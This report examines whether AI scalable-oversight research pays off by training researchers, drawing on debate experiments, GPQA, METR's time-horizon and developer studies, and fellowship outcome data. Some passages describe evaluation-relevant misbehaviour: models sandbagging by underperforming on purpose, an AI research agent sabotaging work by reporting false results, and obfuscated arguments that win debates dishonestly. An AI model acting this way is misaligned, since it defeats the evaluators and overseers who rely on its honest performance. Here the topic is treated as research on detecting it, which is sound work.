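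Two details of that study would help anyone planning another. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the chatbot's earlier answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had changed its answer and was arguing for the right one, so not all 72 are clear examples of good oversight. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching data, in which people with an assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked with the assistant for more than one turn did worse. Some of the success may therefore have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

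An experiment at Google DeepMind deliberately divided the work this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system check 1,918 factual sentences from a chatbot's answers, and it was 87.7% accurate. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the system's search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy on those sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict led people to repeat its mistakes, and showing two opposing analyses, as in a short debate, did not help. The system's verdicts where it was confident, combined with majority verdicts on the rest from people who saw the quotations, were 91.3% accurate over the whole set.

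The researchers later repeated the test with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. This time the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the checker's full analysis with its confidence made people less accurate. A researcher who had run only the first round would have recommended the quotations without knowing that their benefit would not last.

### Which skills belong to oversight research?

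Much of what these projects teach is ordinary experimental method. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance how many participants they needed, and Recchia and colleagues registered their hypotheses before testing them, as a careful psychologist would. Jain and colleagues argue that improving the judgments people make with AI help is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and they take their ideas about over-reliance from that field. Even hiding knowledge from the judge resembles methods used elsewhere. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people check AI answers, used scientific articles with details that its participants were unlikely to know, so that they would have to rely on the tools.

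The table shows how much of each skill comes from oversight work. The divisions are a judgment based on the experiments above, because none of these studies tested the researchers before and after the experiments.

| Skill | Who else teaches it | What an oversight experiment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, paying and managing participants | Psychology, human-computer interaction | Finding people who can lie well |
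| Planning sample sizes and analysing results | Psychology, medicine | Very little |
| Recording and scoring confidence | Psychology, forecasting | Very little |
| Building websites and prompting models | Software and machine-learning projects | Getting a model to argue convincingly for a falsehood |
| Writing hard questions with reliable answers | Examination boards, machine-learning benchmarks | Measuring the gap between experts and capable outsiders |
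| Measuring over-reliance on a machine | Human-computer interaction | Asking what happens when the machine knows more than its user |
| Choosing a comparison | Every experimental science | Representing how developers actually train models |
| Finding the strategy that breaks a procedure | Computer security, economics | A judge who cannot check the final answer |

The skills in the last two rows are the most likely to be particular to this research. An oversight researcher has to give the dishonest party every chance to win, because a protocol that has worked only against weak liars may not work against a stronger one. Psychologists, by contrast, usually want participants to follow the instructions, and benchmark builders usually want the model to do its best. Security researchers also plan for strong adversaries, but they can usually tell afterwards whether the attacker got in. In the situation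 that oversight research prepares for, the judge may never find out that it was deceived. None of this shows whether another kind of project would have taught the same people as much.

People can also pick up part of this skill by playing the game. The New York team held regular feedback sessions in which debaters and judges, including undergraduates, reviewed rounds that had gone wrong. Consultants defending a wrong answer learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other side. Judges learned to demand passages by line number, including some chosen at random, so that the consultant could not control everything they saw.

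## Have those skills been used in frontier safety work?

A researcher who learned how to pay judges for honesty on a debate project may never need to do it again. Defenders of the talent reply therefore need cases where later work drew on the earlier work. The evidence is testimony if someone who did both jobs says that one helped with the other, and shared method if the same technique appears in both but nobody says where it came from. If the only connection is that the same person worked on both, it is a coincidence of personnel. Most of the documented cases come from METR, the independent evaluator that Barnes founded and where Rein works.

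### Timing people at work

METR is best known for measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. One of their 170 tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a 30-fold improvement in the speed of a program that tests trading strategies.

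METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks, and used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. If several people completed a task, its rating is the geometric mean of their times, so times of 10 and 40 minutes give 20. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

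Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a human takes, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so a model has an even chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon. If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula becomes *h*/(*h* + *t*), and a model with a one-hour horizon has a one-in-five chance of completing a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

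These results depend heavily on whom METR timed. When it tried the method on changes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein explained that METR usually pays a bonus for success, which can tempt people to abandon a hard task early and move on to one they expect to pass. Others get bored or have never used the one tool that the task needs. Failures are therefore hard to interpret, and METR leaves them out of the time ratings, even though only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Rein said that including failures would be better in principle, perhaps with the methods that medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, but that it would take more people per task.

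Rein led the work on HCAST, the largest source of these tasks. The full HCAST set has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). HCAST and GPQA share a fairly specific method, which involves matching people to tasks and considering what a bonus rewards. On GPQA, Rein had to stop question writers from profiting from bad questions.

However, GPQA's focus on the gap between specialists and clever outsiders, the part specific to oversight, did not carry over to METR's work. Filan objected that timing only the people who succeed hides how much expertise a task requires, since someone who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers by hand. Rein replied that METR wanted to "factor out" expertise because other benchmarks already covered it and models were strong there. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so nobody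 has to judge work they cannot check.

Only two of the paper's 26 authors, Rein and Barnes, have a documented past in oversight research. A third, Daniel Ziegler, had worked on a related subject, training models from human feedback. Kwa and West led the project, and Rein told Filan that West made the first version of the graph in December 2024.

### A trial with experienced developers

Barnes and Rein, who had both worked on oversight, were also two of the four people who wrote METR's next big study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The study tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster at their real work. Sixteen developers, with an average of five years on the projects concerned, listed tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly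 assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported their own working times.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though this estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the study they still thought that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had forecast a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown.

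Oversight researchers have good reason to care that people misjudge how much a machine has helped them. But the trial's design, with tasks fixed in advance and treatment assigned at random, is what a trained economist would choose, and Joel Becker, who co-led the trial, was one. METR's short biography, *Joel Becker*, gives his background as academic economics. AI Engineer's conference profile, also titled *Joel Becker*, adds econometrics at Bristol, a fellowship at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and graduate work in economics at New York University.

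When METR tried to repeat the trial, participants in effect chose their own treatment. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and paid $50 an hour. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result rules out a slowdown. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they would hate to do by hand. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up had grown. METR asked participants how they had got round the rules, which is good practice. The New York debate team did the same, but so do careful field economists.

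| | New York debate study | Time horizons | Developer trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Skilled debaters, and judges who had not read the story | Professionals with relevant experience | Developers working on their own projects |
| Payment | Judges: hourly wage and a leaderboard | Pay, usually with a bonus for success | $150 an hour |
| Comparison | Debate or a single expert | People or AI agents | The same developers with or without AI |
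| What settles the result | An answer key | Automatic scoring | Time reported by the developer |
| Must someone judge work they cannot check? | Yes | No | No |

There is little evidence that the developer trial used skills from scalable oversight research, beyond the fact that Barnes and Rein worked on both. They may have improved the trial in ways the paper doesn't record, since it lists its authors without describing what each one did.

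### What Barnes and Rein say they learned

The best testimony comes from Barnes, though it concerns a small point. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, another of Filan's interviews, she described giving a trial task to a research engineer from Anthropic. The engineer spent all the available time on an ambitious plan that failed, and scored nothing. Filan asked whether this resembled the trouble social scientists have when people misread a survey question. Barnes said she had run into the problem before, "particularly the stuff I did with human debate experiments". She added that people who answer surveys "will just have crazy misunderstandings of what's going on".

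Someone who ran debate experiments says they taught her something relevant to evaluations. Filan (2021) interviewed her before METR existed, while she was still at OpenAI, partly about what she had learned from seeing how people behaved in debates, so she did not invent her interest in the subject later to explain her career.

Barnes qualified the comparison by saying she had also met the problem elsewhere, including in training data collection at OpenAI and in a separate survey about how much people trust different ways of reflecting on a question. She also called the two problems overlapping but slightly different. Survey respondents may be inattentive or want to please, whereas evaluations often fail for technical reasons that debate experiments would not have taught her about. For example, a task that worked on a researcher's laptop can become impossible in a data centre because a website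 flags the machine as a bot.

Rein's remark that oversight got him started on evaluations is about his motive, not his methods. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists scalable oversight beside evaluations and "careful data collection projects". This fits the idea that he saw them as related, but it doesn't show which interest led to the others.

Rein does describe one lesson from GPQA. In The Transcript Desk's version of his joint interview with Barnes, he says that the usual way to measure progress was to write a set of questions, wait for models to master it, and write a harder one. He counts GPQA as his own contribution to that approach. METR wanted a scale that would last longer, so it used human working time. Building GPQA may well have made Rein more aware of how quickly models master a benchmark. But anyone watching the scores could have learned the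 same thing, and his own remark that successive benchmarks were hard to compare was about the field in general.

### GPQA became a tool for everyone

GPQA has had more influence than any debate experiment. Its creators hoped that its difficulty would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", as quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), but developers have mainly used it to test their models. They generally use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For each question, both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists answered incorrectly. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

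That score is not directly comparable with the specialists' 65%, which covers all 448 questions and rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. Diamond includes a question only if both specialists who checked it agreed with the answer key, so those specialists have a perfect score on it by construction.

GPQA's success as a test of models has made it less useful for its original purpose, testing oversight protocols. A non-expert who accepted every answer from such a model would score 96%, so a protocol has almost no room to improve on trusting the model. Experimenters can still tell the model to argue for a wrong answer, as the New York team did with its consultants, or use a weaker model. But either choice makes the experiment less like the situation it is supposed to represent, in which a strong model is usually right and the judge has to notice when it is wrong.

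The talent reply can't count developers' use of GPQA as a benefit of training Rein. If he had given up research the day after he published it, developers would still have run the questions on every new model, and OpenAI would still have had its 96%. This benefit is a return in tools. It belongs with the findings and products of oversight research, where it is a decent answer to the charge that nobody used any of them, and counting it under training too would count it twice. HCAST is different because it needed Rein, or someone like him, to keep working. If building GPQA helped him build HCAST better, that improvement is a return in people, and it may be much smaller than GPQA's fame would suggest.

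A defender could easily confuse the talent effect with the research output by saying that oversight research "gave the field David Rein and GPQA". Only Rein's training counts toward the talent effect.

### Looking for the strategy that breaks the test

A form of protocol thinking, the skill most particular to oversight, appears in METR's evaluations. Barnes told Filan that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while METR thinks of an evaluation as "more like a protocol". The evaluator improves the model's prompts and tools on one set of tasks, measures it on another set, and looks for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

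A model may do badly on a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Barnes did not think that the models of the time were doing this strategically, but she expected the danger to grow. She suggested telling a model to hide an ability and seeing whether it can. If it can, a low score on the real test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The evaluator can then train the model on examples of the task done well, which should bring the ability out unless the model can resist the training. This is the same kind of reasoning as asking what Ben would do with six minutes and a judge who can check one entry a minute, except that here the dishonest party is trying to look weak instead of trying to win an argument.

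METR also had a person follow a fixed protocol when it tested GPT-4 before release. Early GPT-4 was bad at using websites, but METR expected somebody to fix that soon, so a person stood in for the missing browsing tool. The model could ask the person to describe the page, click a button or type in a field. This let the evaluators see what the model would fail at next. Debate experiments also give people narrow roles and fixed rules, but Barnes explained the choice by the model's limitations and didn't connect it with debate. Both examples count as shared method, and computer security is at least as plausible a source for the first.

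A more direct case comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, applies debate to the kind of safety argument Irving has worked on since joining the institute. The paper is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI developer and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The safety case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate under these rules means being mostly honest, the agent does not become much less honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate a few errors.

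A full safety case would also have to deal with "defeaters", which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. One example is the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found at OpenAI, which could let an agent win debates without being honest. Oversight researchers have had plenty of practice at finding flaws like this.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", so no developer could rely on it to justify a deployment. They say that writing it clarified their thinking and that it became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. Oversight research has therefore been used to help decide what a government body studies, but not yet to show that a particular system is safe.

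This is a clear example of shared method, but only weak evidence of training. Irving helped invent debate, so he didn't learn it on an earlier project. His three co-authors would be better evidence if any of them had learned to look for defeaters on an earlier oversight project, but checking this would require looking at their careers before they joined him. The idea of debate is also a finding, which they could have read about in the 2018 paper.

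Experience with oversight doesn't teach the other half of the job either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with those in industries that have long relied on them, and finds that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea but left out much of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas in AI the case tends to come after development, to justify deployment. A specialist in industrial safety might have noticed this difference sooner than a specialist in debate.

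### Psychologists, economists and a web developer

METR's critics on this point can accept everything Barnes and Rein have said and still argue that METR took its main methods from older subjects and would have had them anyway. Kwa and colleagues say their approach draws on psychometrics, the science of testing people, and particularly on item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR kept the theory's curve but replaced the estimated difficulty with the time people took.

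Statisticians have since used psychometric theory to correct METR's time-horizon measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A course in psychometrics might have prepared METR's staff to find this, but work on a debate experiment would not have.

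The idea of using human time also came from elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing it and cite similar ideas from Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's example partly supports the defender's case, since she also proposed the design behind sandwiching and is now on METR's technical staff. But she had both ideas herself, so this isn't a case of a project training someone.

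METR's staff have varied backgrounds. METR's *Ben West* describes the joint leader of the time-horizon study as a founder of software companies, one of them in health care. The person who leads the creation of new benchmarks has a background in physics, according to METR's *Megan Kinniment*. METR's *Thomas Broadley* says his previous job was as a web developer for an online wholesale marketplace. None of these biographies mentions oversight, but they are only a few lines long and may leave out a short project. METR's current list of 25 technical staff gives no work history, so the share who had worked on oversight can't be calculated from it.

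The objection succeeds against the strong claim that METR's experiments are oversight research. It is weaker against the modest claim that oversight research provided some of the skills METR needed. Barnes and Rein brought some experience of running awkward experiments on people, and METR needed that as well as the different skills of economists and programmers. A head count also understates Barnes's contribution, because a founder influences what everyone else measures.

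METR has recently moved closer to the problem that oversight researchers started with by also studying whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Evaluators cannot settle these questions with an automatic score if the agent has a reason to hide what it did. The skills in the last rows of the earlier table are most likely to be useful to METR in this work.

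## Would these researchers have reached safety teams anyway?

David Rein was already trying to make progress on alignment when he ran debates at New York University, so he might have ended up at METR without the debates. If he had gone elsewhere, METR might have hired someone equally good. Either possibility would reduce the gain from having trained him, so a defender of the talent reply has to address both.

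Participants can say, with some bias, what they would have done without a project, but they usually can't say who else applied for the job they got or how good the runner-up was. An evaluator would have to ask the employer about the other applicants.

### A formula for the gain

A simple formula combines the two questions and gives the gain in full-time safety posts:

gain = *N* × [(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(1 − *d*) + *p*₀ × *s*]

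- *N* is the number of people who took part in the project.
- *p*₁ is the share of them who later hold safety posts.
- *p*₀ is the share who would have held such posts without the project.
- *d* is the share of the extra posts that other people would have filled equally well.
- *s* is the proportional improvement in the work of those who would have come anyway.

The first product inside the brackets covers people the project brought in, minus displacement. The second covers people who would have come anyway and do better work because of the project.

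In this example with invented numbers, 20 people take part in a project and 12 of them later hold safety posts. Without the project, 8 would have done so, so it brings in 4 extra people. Other candidates would have filled 2 of those 4 posts equally well, which leaves a gain of 2. The project also makes the 8 who were coming anyway 10% better at their work, which is worth another 0.8 of a post. The total gain is 2.8 posts, less than a quarter of the 12 that a list of alumni would show.

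The next table keeps the 20 participants, the 12 alumni in safety posts and the 10% improvement, but varies the other two numbers. The new values are also invented.

| Share who would have come anyway (*p*₀) | Nobody else could fill the extra posts (*d* = 0) | Others could fill half (*d* = 0.5) | Others could fill nine in ten (*d* = 0.9) | Others could fill all (*d* = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
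| 0.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The same 12 alumni can represent a gain of more than 8 posts or of less than half a post. In the column for nine-in-ten displacement, the gain is the same however many people would have come anyway, because an extra recruit adds a tenth of a post and so does a 10% improvement in someone who was coming regardless. With more displacement than that, a project does more good by improving committed people than by attracting new ones. A defender who accepts that safety jobs are crowded should therefore argue that the project makes researchers more skilled, but nobody has measured *s* for an oversight project. Barnes's comments about her debate experiments suggest that *s* is above zero for her, but don't indicate how large it is.

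The value of *d* has to describe the whole field rather than a single vacancy, because if METR hires one applicant and the runner-up goes to another evaluator, the field has still gained a person. *p*₀ can also exceed *p*₁, which makes the first product negative. This could happen if a year spent on a failed experiment puts someone off research who would otherwise have joined a safety team.

The formula also leaves out time. A project may get someone into a safety post sooner than they would have arrived otherwise. Those extra months are a one-off gain, while a better or additional researcher goes on being useful. The two gains can be added by converting both to years of work. In the invented example, if the gain of 2.8 posts lasts five years, it adds 14 years of work. If the 8 people who were coming anyway arrive six months early, they add 4 years, or 2 if other people would have done half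 of that work in the meantime. With the lower figure, the total is 16 years. Anyone who expects the next two years to matter more than the three after them can give the early months a higher weight.

### What training programmes report

No study estimates any of these quantities for oversight projects. The closest evidence is mostly about *p*₁ and comes from general AI safety training programmes.

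In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the results published by 17 such programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and AI Safety Camp. The auditor used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's own page.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---:|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
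| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |

Programmes that mentioned what would have happened without them relied only on participants' own opinions. The programmes already have nearly all the data they need for a better comparison, because they reject most applicants and keep their scores and contact details.

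Some of the most impressive figures had the least support. The training organisation BlueDot Impact says a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Either claim may be true. MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated its impact in detail several times and kept the results private, so an unpublished comparison may also exist. Another programme, ML4Good, said the audit had prompted it to publish its own assessment, including a response rate and a cost per outcome. That assessment has no comparison group either, though ML4Good intends to add one for its next cohort.

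MATS has published more than most programs. It surveyed about 157 alumni in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78%, or about 56 people, were doing alignment work. The true share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to reply, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

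78% of respondents said that their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. MATS reported the two answers together, although "probably" is a much stronger claim than "possibly". The question was also about publications rather than jobs. Someone who would have written nothing that summer without MATS might still have been working at a safety organisation a year later.

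One survey answer bears more directly on *p*₀. Thirty per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspects that people this determined would have entered alignment research anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people. That is reasonable, but the answer shows only how much they wanted a place. Many determined people fail to get research jobs, and some of these alumni might have needed the mentoring more than the stipend.

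In a later advertisement, MATS said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, with more than 200 people at organisations including Anthropic, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND. RAND is a policy research institute, so the category is wider than frontier safety teams. MATS said in reply to the audit that it was preparing a new impact analysis, but none seems to have come out by early October 2026.

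The one other source for a recent survey is much less reliable. It is an unsigned and apparently machine-generated website, not an official MATS publication, and it analyses answers that 123 alumni gave in the third quarter of 2025. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If those figures are right, skill was the most common single answer, but résumés, connections and references together came up more than twice as often. Much of the help may therefore have been certification. According to the website, its sample is skewed towards successful alumni.

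### One fellowship after another

The largest collection of career records covers more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS. Of these participants, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship; 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% had done one after. At MATS, 15.1% of participants had already done another fellowship.

This makes *p*₀ harder to estimate. Without MATS, some fellows would have reached the same job through a different fellowship. Adding up each programme's reported placements would also count some people twice. A newcomer who spent three months on an oversight project and then three months on interpretability could be counted as a success for both subjects, and it would be hard to say which project had led to the job.

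The compiler also quickly estimated that about 80% of the people in his records were working in AI safety. He used AI tools and his own judgment, had no formal definition of safety work, and told readers to treat the result as a rough indication. He separately estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier developers outside their safety teams. He asked for help finding out how many would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, and nobody seems to have answered since.

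Of the 17 programmes in the audit, only AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and is probably the oldest, has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Some participants became much more active in research afterwards, but they might have done so without the camp. Comparing participants before and after can't show whether the camp made the difference, because growing interest could have led them both to apply and to do more research.

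The objection that people would have reached safety teams anyway is weaker for those who hadn't already chosen AI safety, such as the undergraduate debaters in the New York study. They would be a better test of whether the research draws people into the field than the researchers who ran the study, though there were few of them. Nobody appears to have reported what the debaters did next.

There is also a little evidence about rejected applicants. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, a page on the same unsigned website, reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. So a fair number of people reapply after a rejection, and some get in later. This should raise estimates of *p*₀, but it's unclear by how much, because the page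 doesn't report how many rejected applicants gave up.

### Would someone else have filled the post?

Programmes have published almost nothing on displacement. The auditor found only one organisation that came close to addressing it, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it had not been considering. This is better evidence than a list of placements because it covers the employer's search as well as the candidate's career. However, it does not show whether these hires were better than the people the employers would otherwise have hired.

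Research vacancies look fairly easy to fill. Two organisations that run AI safety programmes say that these vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs in management and operations may attract five or fewer. They were announcing a residency for people who want management and operations jobs, so they had a reason to stress the contrast. Qualified applicants also vary widely in ability. If the best applicant is far better than the next, losing that person is a serious loss even if forty others applied.

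Better evidence on what limits hiring comes from interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even organisations with money hold back from hiring and look for people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had supervisors available, but internal headcount limits stopped them from growing.

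Both limits raise *d* for junior researchers. If a team can supervise only two newcomers, a third good candidate has to replace one of them or go elsewhere, regardless of which project trained her. The interviews are weaker evidence than a count of vacancies would be. MATS presents them as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it has an interest in the answer because it trains people for these employers.

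In its answer to the audit, MATS said that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. For its earlier winter 2024–25 cohort, however, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 scholars in total, when MATS expected to accept about 80, so a lack of mentors evidently did not limit the size of that cohort. But the 87 were not all equally suitable, and MATS was choosing among them according to experts' views of their research. Advising a fellow for a few months, with help from the programme's staff, is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years.

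Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for because too few applicants meet their standard. An applicant who just meets that standard doesn't take anyone else's place in the fellowship, though she may later compete with other alumni for a job.

The answer also depends on how well reviewers can tell applicants apart. The unsigned website's overview of selection at MATS (2026) compared admitted applicants' submissions with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. The comparison included only people who had passed selection, which makes any link look weaker, and mentors' ratings are imprecise. Still, if reviewers struggle to predict who will do well, the last person they admit and the first they turn away are probably close in ability, so giving the place to one instead of the other would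 change little for the field.

### What the programmes say in reply

MATS says that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it never set out to admit only those who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. It also argues that its fellows couldn't yet get the jobs they wanted. A full-time post at a safety organisation pays more and carries more prestige than MATS, so anyone offered one would presumably have taken it.

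That is a good reason to think that few fellows had an equivalent job waiting when they started, but it doesn't show where they would have been a year later, which is what *p*₀ is about. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The survey asked about papers, so MATS may have sped up careers by more or less than this. Speed is easier to observe than what fellows would have done without the programme, because a programme could record how long its fellows and comparable applicants each took to find a first job.

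Another reply is that certification saves employers time, even if a programme adds nobody to the field. The MATS interviews support this, since hiring managers trusted experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose judgment they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. One complaint was that every professor calls his students brilliant. Some managers asked for four-week trials, which would screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

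The formula includes this saving only when it leads to a better hire, so a fuller account would add the hours employers save. But almost any technical project would save the same hours. Some managers also found three months too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who only do well under close guidance, so a short oversight project may not be a very good way to screen candidates.

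The most consequential reply is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who had selected participants for ML4Good expected that the best three in a group of fifteen would often achieve more than the other twelve combined. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo has said that it would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought that something like the research direction pursued at Timaeus, another of the start-ups, would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

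The formula treats every post as equal, so it leaves this out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one participant in twenty founds an organisation worth ten ordinary posts. If she would not have founded it without the project, and no one else would have founded anything similar, the project gains ten posts from her alone, several times the 2.8 in the worked example. If she would have founded it anyway but runs it 10% better because of the project, the gain is one post.

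The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This may often be right for people who join an existing team, but it is less convincing for founders, since meeting a co-founder or first funder can depend on being in a particular place at the right time. A founder also creates posts, so the people she hires displace fewer others, although she may recruit senior staff whom other safety organisations needed. In a statement that is good evidence about Apollo, Hobbhahn credits the programme as a whole, with no sign that a project on scalable oversight contributed.

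### The first projects and the class of 2026

The answer probably depends a lot on when someone was trained. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, AI Safety Camp was just starting and MATS was several years away. An outsider who wanted to learn this kind of research had few places to go, so joining an oversight project could have made a large difference.

By 2026 there were many more research fellowships, which by one estimate will graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people this year. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and lists scalable oversight among its mentors' subjects, so a newcomer can now study it at an AI developer. If any one oversight project didn't exist, a newcomer today would have many others to choose from. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but anyone good enough for one has at least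 a fair chance of getting into another.

The formula, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much this might matter. In the first case, 20% of twenty outsiders in 2020 would have reached safety posts anyway, 60% end up in them, and skill improves by 10%. If others could have filled a fifth of the extra posts equally well, the gain is 6.8 posts. In the second case, 50% of twenty newcomers in 2026 would have reached safety posts anyway, and others could have filled 80% of the extra posts equally well. With the other numbers unchanged, the gain is 1.4 posts.

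The comparison overstates the early projects' gain, because there were fewer safety posts then and some people trained in 2020 will have given up waiting for one. If only 40% of the early group reached a safety post, the gain falls to 3.6, which is still more than twice the later group's.

The early projects also had few outsiders to train. Of the 36 authors traced earlier in the report, 24 already worked at OpenAI or Anthropic when they wrote their papers. Many of them might have done safety work anyway, in which case the gain has to come from skill or time. If all 24 would have stayed in safety and each improved by 10% (an invented figure), the gain would be worth 2.4 posts. The other 12 authors, except perhaps Rein, fit the favourable case better.

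Some of those early people have since become more valuable. A researcher who learned to run experiments in 2020 has six years' experience in 2026 and may be able to supervise others, and employers say they lack supervisors. If she can supervise three juniors whom no one else has time for, her arrival adds four posts to the field. If an oversight project brought her in, its effect has grown since she left it, but a count of its alumni's jobs would include only her own.

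This is the strongest argument for the early projects, and it depends on people who were junior researchers then and are mentors now. The known mentors don't quite fit. MATS advertises Samuel Bowman as a mentor, but he wasn't a beginner when he started working on oversight, and neither was Irving. Their junior co-authors are more likely examples, though most of their later careers haven't been checked.

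The forecasts are less encouraging for people who start now. Employers interviewed by MATS expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. They said senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. They expected to want more people who can choose promising questions and check AI's work. Checking AI's work is close to what oversight experiments are about. The defender's case would be stronger if juniors who had run such experiments were better at this than other juniors, but the interviews didn't cover that.

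## How could the training effect be measured?

Governments fund a lot of science with no foreseeable use, and part of the return is trained people. Economists have therefore tried to estimate the value of research training, mostly in particle physics and medicine. Their methods could be adapted to oversight projects, though some would carry over much better than others.

### The salary premium at the Large Hadron Collider

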